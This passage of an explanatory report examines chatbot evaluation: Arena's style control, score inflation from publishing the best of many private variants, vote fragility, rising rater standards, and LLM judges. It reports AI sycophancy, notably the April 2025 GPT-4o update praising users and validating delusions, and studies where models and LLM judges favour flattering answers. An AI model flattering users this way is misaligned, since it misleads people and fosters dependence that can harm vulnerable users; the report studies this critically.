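Arena's results for very negative answers support this objection. These answers did well, and Arena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them, or make fun of them. A polite, neutral reply to that request is a worse answer because of its tone, but sentiment control is meant to remove the effect of tone from the model's score.

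The usual reply is that style control estimates which model people would prefer if the answers had the same length, layout and tone, and that this doesn't imply style is worthless. The estimate is useful to a company that will set its own house style, since a line of instructions can often make a model briefer or plainer but can't make it much better at mathematics. A company that plans to deploy a model without changing its style has more reason to use the ordinary ranking.

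Style control works less well for individual answers. It estimates one average effect for length across all kinds of questions, but an extra page may improve a tutorial and ruin the answer to a yes-or-no question. The adjusted scores are a good warning that style influenced a ranking, but they can't show which votes were mistaken, so the style-controlled ranking is also an imperfect answer key.

### Rerunning a judge on the released battles

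Arena's published battles are the best public material for testing a judge on this case. Each includes the user's prompt, both answers and the vote. With 2,000 battles chosen at random, a judge's rate of agreement with the votes would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. For a group of 100 battles, such as those about programming, the margin could be as large as ten points.

In about August 2025, over a year ago, LMArena's page on Hugging Face still listed a working app for viewing the battle conversations. Its owner can switch the app off at any time, so a team planning such a test should check that the app still works and save a copy of the battles it uses.

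Arena corrected the public's impression of which model had earned the score, but it did not revise the verdicts in individual battles or mark those in which the worse answer had won. The team could find some of these battles by asking experts to check a sample of the answers for accuracy and completeness.

The team could also collect new answers, which outsiders can no longer do with the April GPT-4o. Anyone with the downloadable Maverick can give it the same prompts and ask the judge to compare its answers with the experimental version's. The setup needs care, because Al-Dahle blamed some of the uneven quality that early users saw on services that had not yet configured the model properly. If the score of 1273 is right, voters would prefer the experimental answers about 70% of the time. A judge that chose them about as often would share the voters' overall preference, while one closer to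 50% would favor Meta's tuning less than voters did.

To find out whether style was responsible, the team could rewrite the experimental answers in a plain tone, without emojis or headings, and run the judge again. If the rewriting preserved the content, any consistent change in the judge's choices would come from the style. The voters' reasons would remain uncertain, however, unless people voted on the rewritten answers too.

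LMArena (2025) later released 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025, including some in which people voted on the downloadable Maverick, the version Meta actually released. A team could use these votes to test whether a judge also matches the public on that version, but not to compare the two Mavericks answer by answer, because they answered different prompts and often faced different opponents.

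## How much does choosing the best of many private variants inflate a score?

If the variants are equally good and each has about 3,000 votes, publishing only the best score adds roughly 10 to 15 points. When the variants differ in quality, picking the best can add 50 points, but most of that gain reflects a real difference in how much voters like them. Arena and its critics disagree largely because the critics count both gains as inflation, while Arena counts only the gain from chance.

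### How researchers found the private variants

Arena does not announce which variants developers are testing, so Singh and colleagues used a script to prompt the anonymous models for their identities. The script opened about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025, 5,864 in total. A typical answer was "Llama, trained by Meta." Arena discards votes from battles in which a response reveals a model's identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking.

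The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because another 14 models did not identify their developer, a few attributions depend on one or two answers, and models can name the wrong developer. For example, some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT.

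A developer could see the results of these tests privately, release one variant and leave the others' scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But it also promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear.

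Neither side is neutral. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this. Arena was defending its own product. But anyone with a calculator can check most of the argument about the size of the effect.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Suppose a developer enters the same model twice under different codenames. Its true score, the one it would get from unlimited votes, is 1200. With limited votes, each entry is equally likely to score 1190 or 1210, so a single entry averages 1200. The higher of the two scores is 1190 only if both entries score 1190, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is 1210. A developer who publishes the higher score therefore reports 1205 on average, 5 points above the model's true score.

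Singh and colleagues prove that, in general, the highest score among several equally good variants is higher on average than a single variant's score. Let F(x) be the probability that one variant scores x or less. If N such variants get independent scores, the probability that all of them score x or less is F(x)^N. With two or more variants, this is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. The highest score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed any such x, so its average is higher. The only exception is when the scores have no random variation.

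### How much luck alone can add

The size of the effect depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score. In a series of n evenly matched battles, the win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of Arena score under the Bradley-Terry formula. The standard error of the score is therefore

s = 347/√n

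if the opponents' scores are already known precisely. With 3,000 votes, s is 6.3 points.

If the errors are normally distributed, the best score among 2 equally good variants is on average 0.56 standard errors above their true score. The figure is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Multiplying these figures by s gives the expected inflation in points.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
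|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The first few extra variants inflate the best score most. With 3,000 votes per variant, going from 10 variants to 50 adds only 4 points. Cutting the votes per variant from 3,000 to 1,000 adds 11 points to the best of 50.

For 50 variants with 3,000 votes, Arena estimates about 11 points, slightly below the 14 in the table. Ties could explain the difference, because Arena counts a tie as half a win, which makes the results less variable. If 40% of votes were ties, the 14 points would fall to 11. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case because they use √(2 ln N) for the number of standard errors, which is an upper bound and gives 2.80 instead of 2.25. The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck alone are therefore only a few points apart.

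A 14-point advantage raises a model's chance of winning a battle from 50% to 52%. Most users would never notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

Luck was probably a small part of Maverick's high score. Among 27 equally good variants, luck would have raised the top score by about 13 points with 3,000 votes each, or 22 with 1,000. The experimental Maverick scored roughly 144 points above the version Meta released, so most of that gap must come from real differences between the two models.

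### What if the variants really differ?

Developers rarely have a reason to test 27 copies of the same model. Singh and colleagues say that late in development, a company often has several candidates with similar overall results but different strengths, and a clear lead on Arena can decide which one it releases. They therefore simulated variants with different true scores, averaging 1200, and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew.

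The preprint's main text and appendix report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but its summary of findings reports about 100 points from testing 10. These results are incompatible because, in the same simulation, the best of 20 variants cannot score lower on average than the best of 10. The smaller figure has better support because it appears in both places that describe the simulation in detail. The larger one may be left over from an earlier version, since *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena's method, criticizes a claimed gain of 100 points.

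Singh, Nan and colleagues later presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The abstract there repeats the finding about 27 variants, but neither it nor the text of their slides gives a figure for the simulated gain. Anyone citing the simulation should therefore use 50 points for 20 variants and mention that the simulation assumes real differences between the variants.

Most of the gain comes from that assumption. For the best of 20 to gain 50 points, the variants' measured scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only 6. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily and that their result depends on it. This is a fair criticism of the number, but Arena's alternative also assumes a spread. *Feedback on Figure 7* simulates identical submissions, which sets the real spread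 to zero.

Singh and colleagues also work through an example with 50 variants, 3,000 votes each and a true spread of 20 points, and put the gain at about 56 points. With the more exact multiplier of 2.25, it is 47. About 43 of those 47 points are real, meaning new voters would confirm them, and only 4 are luck. Luck adds less here than the 14 points it adds among identical variants, because a variant that is much better than the others can win without it.

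As the paper points out, some of the gain remains even with unlimited votes. That remainder is the winner's true lead over the average variant, which is not an error in its published score, yet the paper calls the whole gain selection bias. Arena is right about this part of the gain. It replied that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing.

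The researchers also object that the practice is unfair. In another simulation, one company has weaker models on average but tests several and publishes the best, while its rival submits only one. The first company ends up higher on the leaderboard. Its published model may really be the better of the two, but the ranking then partly depends on the number of attempts, so it would mislead a reader who takes it as a comparison of how well the two companies build models.

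"Better" here also means only that Arena's voters like the model more. If one of 27 variants wins because it is more cheerful or writes longer answers, new voters with the same taste will confirm its lead.

### How much of a lead should survive new votes?

The share of the winner's lead that one can expect to survive is called the shrinkage factor:

share = t² / (t² + s²)

t is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, s is the standard error of each measured score, and the lead is the winner's score minus the average score of all the variants. The formula assumes that the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed. None of the lead should survive if the variants are identical (t = 0), and half of it should survive if t equals s.

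For the best of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, the expected results are as follows.

| True spread of variants (t) | Winner's observed lead | Part that survives | Part that disappears | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0% |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 | 71% |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 | 91% |

A developer can estimate t from its own results. Suppose its 27 measured scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Squaring this gives 144, and subtracting the 40 from random error (6.3 squared) leaves 104, so t is about 10. The developer should then expect the winner to keep about 71% of its lead.

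An outsider who sees only the winning score and its published margin of error cannot do this calculation. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. With three equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, the inflation would be about 5 points.

### The live tests on Arena

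Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. They also compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
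| Identical copies | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | About 15 | 4 |
| Different versions | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | About 17 | 9 |

The standard errors of the gaps follow from the published intervals, if these are 95% intervals, as is usual.

Arena objected that the identical copies had overlapping intervals, so the difference in their scores was within statistical noise. It quoted slightly different figures, 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22), which support the same conclusion. Two identical models with this many votes would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

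This is a good answer to the objection that Arena measured the copies badly, but not to the complaint about selection, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting ordinary noise. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company that published only the score of 1069 would have placed above all four. If it had submitted the model once, it might have scored 1052 and placed below them.

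Voters probably did find the higher-scoring of the two different versions better, even though their intervals also overlap. The gap between the scores is about 2.2 times its standard error, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

The true gap was probably smaller than 38 points. If versions like these have a true spread of 20 points, the shrinkage formula suggests that a gap of about 28 points would remain after new votes. The pair also gives a crude estimate of the spread, about 24 points after subtracting the expected noise, which is close to what the simulation seems to assume. However, one pair of models from one company is very weak evidence, and the researchers describe the two scores as "extreme ends". The spread among Meta's 27 variants could be much smaller or larger, and Meta has the data to calculate it.

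### Private tests also supply training data

A developer that runs its own models during a test sees the prompts that Arena's visitors type, so testing more variants gives it more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training versions of a model on different mixtures with the same total training budget. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the Arena Hard Auto benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

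Arena replied that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses an LLM judge in place of human voters, so the result does not show a gain on Arena itself. The researchers chose the benchmark because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing many existing models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment shows that the extra data made the judge prefer the model's answers, but not whether human voters would have agreed. The researchers could have tested that by entering the trained versions on Arena.

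If voters did agree, the gain would be in the model's true Arena score. The calculations above assume that score stays fixed during a test, so they leave out anything a company gains by testing variants, training on the prompts and testing again.

### Arena's remedy

In its reply, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. Google's 10 variants would not have met this condition, although choosing the best of 10 equally good variants inflates the score by about 10 points when each has 3,000 votes.

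Arena also said that fresh votes quickly reduce the bias to zero. How quickly depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, as its wording implies it does. Suppose the best of 50 equally good variants enters the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and a score 14 points too high by chance. After 2,000 new votes, the original votes still make up 60% of the total, and the score is still about 9 points too high. The error falls below one point only after the model has about 43,000 votes in total, slightly more than the March GPT-4o had in October 2025. Using only the new votes would remove the bias at once, but with 2,000 of them the standard error would be 7.8 points.

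The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy drops the threshold of 10. It marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has "enough fresh votes" after release, without giving a number. Developers may still test multiple variants and can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Arena reports the results to them privately. An undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules.

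For publicly released models, by contrast, the policy does not let Arena pause or stop a test once it begins, and Arena publishes the score when the test ends. A similar rule for private variants would largely meet the researchers' demand. According to The Decoder, Arena lets each developer decide how many variants to test. Readers of the leaderboard therefore still can't tell whether a new model's score came from the developer's only attempt or the best of 30.

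Singh and colleagues found that Arena's released data seems to leave out battles involving private variants. A team that recalculates a model's score from its public battles may therefore avoid most of the inflation from picking a lucky variant, but it cannot learn from this data how many variants the developer rejected.

### How few votes can change first place

An inflation of 10 points matters most when the leading models are nearly tied, and the gap between them can be much smaller than 10 points. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an older Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

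There are too many possible sets of votes to try them all, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes that most helped the leading model, and recalculated all the scores exactly. The reported changes are therefore certain, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would have the same effect.

Both decisive votes were upsets, in which one version of GPT-4 lost to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and to a model ranked 45th. The Bradley-Terry method gives upsets a lot of influence. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it. Even so, one such loss would move the score of a model with 5,000 votes by less than a fifth of a point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have had almost identical scores.

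Removing the two most damaging votes out of 57,477 is a worst case, and nothing suggests that anyone did so. Professional basketball also looks fragile under this test, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Still, the result shows that asking which model came first can be nearly meaningless even with tens of thousands of votes, so a judge that put the other GPT-4 first would have made no real mistake.

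Rankings from more careful comparisons were harder to change. On MT-bench, a set of 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 expert votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader. They suggest this was because the voters were experts and the questions were carefully designed. MT-bench also included only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead.

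Replacing the human voters with an LLM judge did not reliably make first place more secure. Removing 9 of 49,938 judge verdicts changed the leader on Arena questions, and removing 40 of 2,400 changed it on MT-bench. The judge's leader was slightly harder to change than the human voters' leader on Arena questions, but easier to change on MT-bench.

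## When does a recorded verdict count as wrong, and when has taste only changed?

A recorded verdict counts as wrong if the evidence at the time did not support it. If the evidence did support it but people would judge the same answers differently today, their standards have changed, and the verdict is still an accurate record of the earlier standards.

By this test, all three cases from spring 2025 involve errors. Arena's voters chose a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta did not release. Developers who tested private variants could choose the highest score to publish, so the published score was probably too high. OpenAI asked whether users liked the April GPT-4o update, but needed to know whether it was good for them. Collecting new votes on the same models a week later would have exposed only one of these errors.

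| Problem | Example | New votes a week later | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judged model was not the released one | Llama 4 Maverick | Same result | Checking which version people tried |
| The score was picked for being high | Best of several private variants | Lower score, on average | The new votes |
| The signal measured liking instead of benefit | April GPT-4o update | Same result | Evidence about honesty or harm |
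| None, but standards later moved | Old ratings of unchanged models | Same result | Votes collected months later |

A verdict can have several of these problems at once. The experimental Maverick's score may have had all three, and correcting the model name in the records would fix only one.

### Rising standards on Arena

Developers often update a model without changing its name, which makes it hard to tell whether people's standards have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, therefore used only models that stay fixed, such as dated versions and models with published weights. They analysed 1,260,967 blind Arena votes on 2,231 pairs of these models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. They compared each pair only with itself over time, which avoided confusing a change in voters with a change in which models were on the site.

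Within the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' preferences between the two models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend up or down. Given the margin of error, its share could have changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction over those seven months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The evidence for 2023 is weaker. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models.

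Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a threshold. A voter rejects both answers if neither reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose a voter would rate two answers 5 and 6 out of 10. If the threshold is 4, the voter picks the second answer. If the threshold later rises to 7, the voter clicks "both are bad", although the second answer still seems better.

The rise was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation, and 1.30 on easy English prompts, so harder questions alone do not explain it. Changes to Arena's interface did not explain it either. Individual voters who judged the same pair at least a month apart also became harsher, by 2.30 points a month, so the rise was not just a result of newcomers replacing more lenient voters. That figure rests on only 11,642 votes, and the researchers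 identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so the estimate combines many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs with votes spanning at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. The log contains no text, so a change in the prompts may have gone unnoticed. It also cannot show whether voters demanded more or just got better at spotting flaws.

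Even at the higher rate, standards rise far too slowly to explain why OpenAI reversed its verdict on the April GPT-4o update within days.

### Correcting old ratings with reference pairs

Voters became harsher towards nearly all the unchanged models at once, so the change on some pairs can be used to correct the ratings of others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15% to 23% between January and June for pairs that include one model, and by 7 points for unchanged pairs without it. The correction subtracts those 7 points as a change in the voters, leaving 1 point that could come from the model or from the questions people asked it.

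Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each over four months or more. Before the correction, 17 of them seemed to be getting significantly worse, although none had changed. The correction cut the average trend by about 86%, from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models kept a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the method does not work equally well for every model.

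An old absolute rating, such as "acceptable" or "both are bad", therefore needs a date and a reference from the same period. On the fourteen long-running pairs, an LLM judge that matched the later voters perfectly would call both answers bad in 23.3% of comparisons. Earlier voters did so in 15.5%, so the judge would disagree with at least 7.8% of their votes. A backtest against those votes would count the disagreements as mistakes, even though the judge had matched current standards.

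A team can check whether raters have changed by saving a fixed set of prompts and answers and asking people to rate it again from time to time. This is a stricter test than keeping old models on a voting site, where the prompts keep changing. If the fixed answers get lower ratings than before, the raters have changed.

Old pairwise choices are safer, at least if the results for 2024 hold generally. But the gaps between Arena-style scores can still shrink when more voters choose "both are bad", because the rating method that Chen and colleagues use counts that vote as half a win for each model. Suppose 70% of votes pick a winner and the stronger model gets 66.5% of those. Its lead is then about 82 points. If only 56% of votes pick a winner and the stronger model still gets 66.5% of those, its lead falls to 65 points. The order of the models is unchanged, but a team comparing old and new score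 gaps would wrongly conclude that the weaker model had caught up.

If a company wants to know whether customers are satisfied today, it should use today's standard and not correct for the change in taste. It does need that correction to tell whether its model has deteriorated.

### Who may overturn a verdict?

Whether a recorded verdict was wrong or taste has only changed depends on what the verdict was about. A vote records which answer someone preferred, and nobody else is well placed to say they preferred a different one. A launch decision is a judgment that a model is good enough for hundreds of millions of people, which other evidence can contradict. For GPT-4o, the possible authorities are the developer, a written standard, experts, and the same users later on, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

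The case continued when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested. Some had relied on the older models as therapists and friends, according to Goldman (2025) in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Within a week OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Sam Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

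These users were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had fully withdrawn. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names the November 2024 version as its replacement, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries name the March 2025 version. Either way, the August protest does not show that OpenAI was right to launch the April update.

#### The developer

The developer has the test data and can withdraw a model, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. After the April launch, OpenAI wrote that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly, and overruled their approval of the update. In August it brought back GPT-4o after users asked for it. Both decisions may have been right, since the April update had a specific fault and the August users had lost a tool they relied on. But both ended a public outcry, so they don't show that OpenAI would overturn a verdict when nobody was complaining.

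OpenAI then built part of what these users wanted into later models. In January, OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to move creative work to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

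That figure understates demand if it counts all users, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and they had to pick it over a newer default. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts the figure at roughly 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Some of them tried to recreate the model on their own computers.

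#### A written standard

A written standard can settle a dispute without hindsight if it is older than the verdict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is dated 11 April, almost two weeks before the GPT-4o update began rolling out. It states that the model should give constructive criticism and not act like "a sponge that doles out praise". In one of its examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and praising the poem without mentioning the error breaks the rule. An outsider could have applied that rule to the update on the day it launched, and *SpecEval* (2025) later cited the update as a clear case of a model breaking OpenAI's specification.

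The Spec can also separate what the August users wanted from what went wrong in April. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adapt its tone to what a user seems to want, but that rules such as those on truthfulness give way only to an explicit instruction. The April 2025 Spec puts the rule against sycophancy at this stricter level. A thumbs up for flattery is not an explicit instruction, so OpenAI could make a model warmer without accepting that false praise was good.

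Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts. GPT-4o followed the Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. By this standard, the August users were asking for the worse model. But the researchers warn that some of the difference comes from measuring old models against a newer Spec, and that the scores are not weighted by how people use the models. The grader was also GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model they compared.

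The main weakness of the Model Spec as a standard is that OpenAI both writes it and is judged by it. OpenAI had already revised the Spec in February and April 2025. When it finds that training has taught a model to break the Spec, it may correct either the model or the Spec. A team that uses the Spec to revise a verdict should therefore use the version in force when the verdict was recorded and treat later versions as new standards.

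Public preferences also influence the Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Spec. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements and set others aside. These changes make the Spec more representative, but they also make it depend more on what people happen to like.

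#### Experts

OpenAI's expert testers were right about the April update, but one success does not show how reliable they are.

Experts are less likely to agree on whether GPT-4o should have come back. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. She also said some users were so attached to GPT-4o that losing it could feel like losing a friend. If the model helps some people and harms others, experts can describe both effects, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them.

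#### The same users later

Asking the same people again respects their preferences and gives them time to notice a problem. OpenAI has not published such a follow-up with the people in its April A/B test.

The August users are the closest substitute, and many of them still wanted GPT-4o after long use. But they were not a fair sample, because people who had tired of the flattery had less reason to campaign for the model. A dependent user's wish to keep a chatbot may also be a symptom of harm, so it is poor evidence that there was none.

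A follow-up would be better if it asked people to choose between the original two answers again, rather than only to rate one again. The Arena voters became harsher about models that had not changed, so a lower rating after six months might reflect higher standards instead of regret. The follow-up should also find out whether people followed the advice and how it turned out.

For the April launch, the Spec provides the strongest grounds for overturning the verdict, because OpenAI had published the relevant rule before anyone knew the result. It is less useful for judging the return of GPT-4o. That dispute was mostly about warmth and attachment, and letting people choose the model may have been more reasonable than declaring one side wrong.

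### Which verdicts get re-examined?

People mostly re-examine launches that cause an outcry. The April GPT-4o update was easy to ridicule because a single screenshot could show the fault. A model that is slightly too agreeable, or gives slightly worse medical advice, may never produce a screenshot worth sharing.

The March version of GPT-4o had a less obvious problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's leaders began receiving strange emails that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The Decoder points out that these emails sounded like praise but were a warning that the chatbot was validating delusions. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused each crisis, and they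 don't all involve the same version. But they suggest that OpenAI missed a serious problem when much of the feedback sounded positive.

Rejected candidates get even less attention. One of the April versions that OpenAI discarded before the A/B test might have been better than both the version it launched and the one it restored, but users never saw it, so they could not complain that it was rejected.

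A hypothetical company that has decided on 300 candidates shows how misleading the known errors can be.

| Decision | Candidates | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions the company discovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Reject | 200 | 20 | 0 |

The company knows of 4 errors in 300 decisions, or about 1%, but the true figure is 40, or 13%. All four are launches that it should have stopped. An LLM judge that always preferred the old model would get all four right. It would also reject the 80 good launches, along with the 20 good candidates that the company wrongly turned down.

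Outsiders have a similar problem interpreting a public failure. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that they may be unable to tell whether an incident is isolated or part of a wider problem, and that a developer's overall record of following its specification could help. Complaints can also mislead, since people may say a model has got worse when only their standards have risen.

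A company can reduce this bias by choosing past decisions at random, including rejections, and re-examining them all in the same way. It would need to keep the rejected models, and the reviewers should not know which candidates it launched. Even a small review would help. If reviewers found 4 errors in 30 randomly chosen decisions, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 31%, which is imprecise but enough for this company to learn that its known error rate of 1% was far too low.

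## Do LLM judges share the human liking for flattery and style?

LLM judges share some of the human liking for flattery and style, and they may favor flattery more than people do. In a test of judges from early 2025, they chose the flattering answer in about four out of five pairs, while human raters chose it in about half. On Arena questions, however, judges gave less credit than voters did for length and an engaging manner. A company that uses a judge to re-examine old launch decisions can't assume that the judge lacks its users' biases, or that it shares them exactly.

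### How flattery affects people

In 2023, before the GPT-4o update, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured an answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared how people rate sycophantic answers with how those answers affect them. Participants received a sycophantic or non-sycophantic answer about a conflict with another person, then rated the answer and their own position.

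| What participants rated | Effect of a sycophantic answer (rating points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.38 | 0.09 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.29 | 0.09 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.31 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.51 | 0.13 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.08 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood of repairing the conflict | −0.53 | 0.14 |

People thought the sycophantic answers were better and were more inclined to come back, much as OpenAI's test users reportedly were with HH. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

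The effect on people's belief that they were right was about 0.31 points larger for each extra point in how favourably they already viewed AI. If regular ChatGPT users think better of AI than other people do, the effect on them could be larger than the average in the table. The study measured what people intended to do about the conflict, which may differ from what they later did.

### How often judges choose the flattering answer

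*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares LLM judges with people directly, using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. For sycophancy, the researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the sycophancy. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

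Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The LLM judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

With 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The scoring may explain a little of it, because people could call a tie but the judges had to pick an answer. A pair counted towards the sycophantic answer only if the majority chose it, so ties lowered the human figure. But about a third of the pairs would have to be ties before people's rate on the remaining pairs reached even 75%.

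The researchers tested four other features in the same way: length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. Across all five, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. These figures include four reward models, which score single answers for use in training. The reward models came closest to people on list formatting, disagreeing about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. High agreement on that feature would therefore partly reflect a shared preference for lists.

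All three LLM judges are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, provides some indirect evidence. It gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, messages from users whose claims called for correction or caution. The models wrongly went along with the user in 0.2% to 48% of their answers, depending on the model. But writing a candid answer and choosing between two answers are different tasks, and a model may do well at one and badly at the other.

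Judges also differ in what they reward. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed in 85.9% of comparisons about which answer had more of a given attribute, such as detail. They differed more in how much weight they gave each attribute. Gemma-3-27B's choices, for example, depended more on empathy than on correctness. The figure of 75 to 85% is therefore a reason to test a new judge for flattery, but it can't be used to estimate that judge's result.

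### Why were the raters not drawn to flattery?

Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters were indifferent to flattery on average, which is puzzling because Cheng's participants rated sycophantic answers higher and OpenAI's test users seemed to like the April update.

The results may conflict less than they appear to. With only 100 pairs, a figure of about 50% is compatible with a true preference of 55% for flattery, which could show up as a clear win in a large A/B test. The April update's unpublished lead may have been that small, or may have come partly from its other changes.

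Another possibility is that flattery works mainly on the person being flattered. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters read replies to opinions they had not expressed, and praise for a stranger's question may just look like padding.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of three sets of human choices gives this explanation some support. An LLM grader rated how far each answer went along with the user's claim and judged whether the claim was valid. On 299 test items, its labels matched the human majority's 92% of the time. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

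| Dataset | Who chose | Margin for the more agreeable answer, all claims | Margin when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
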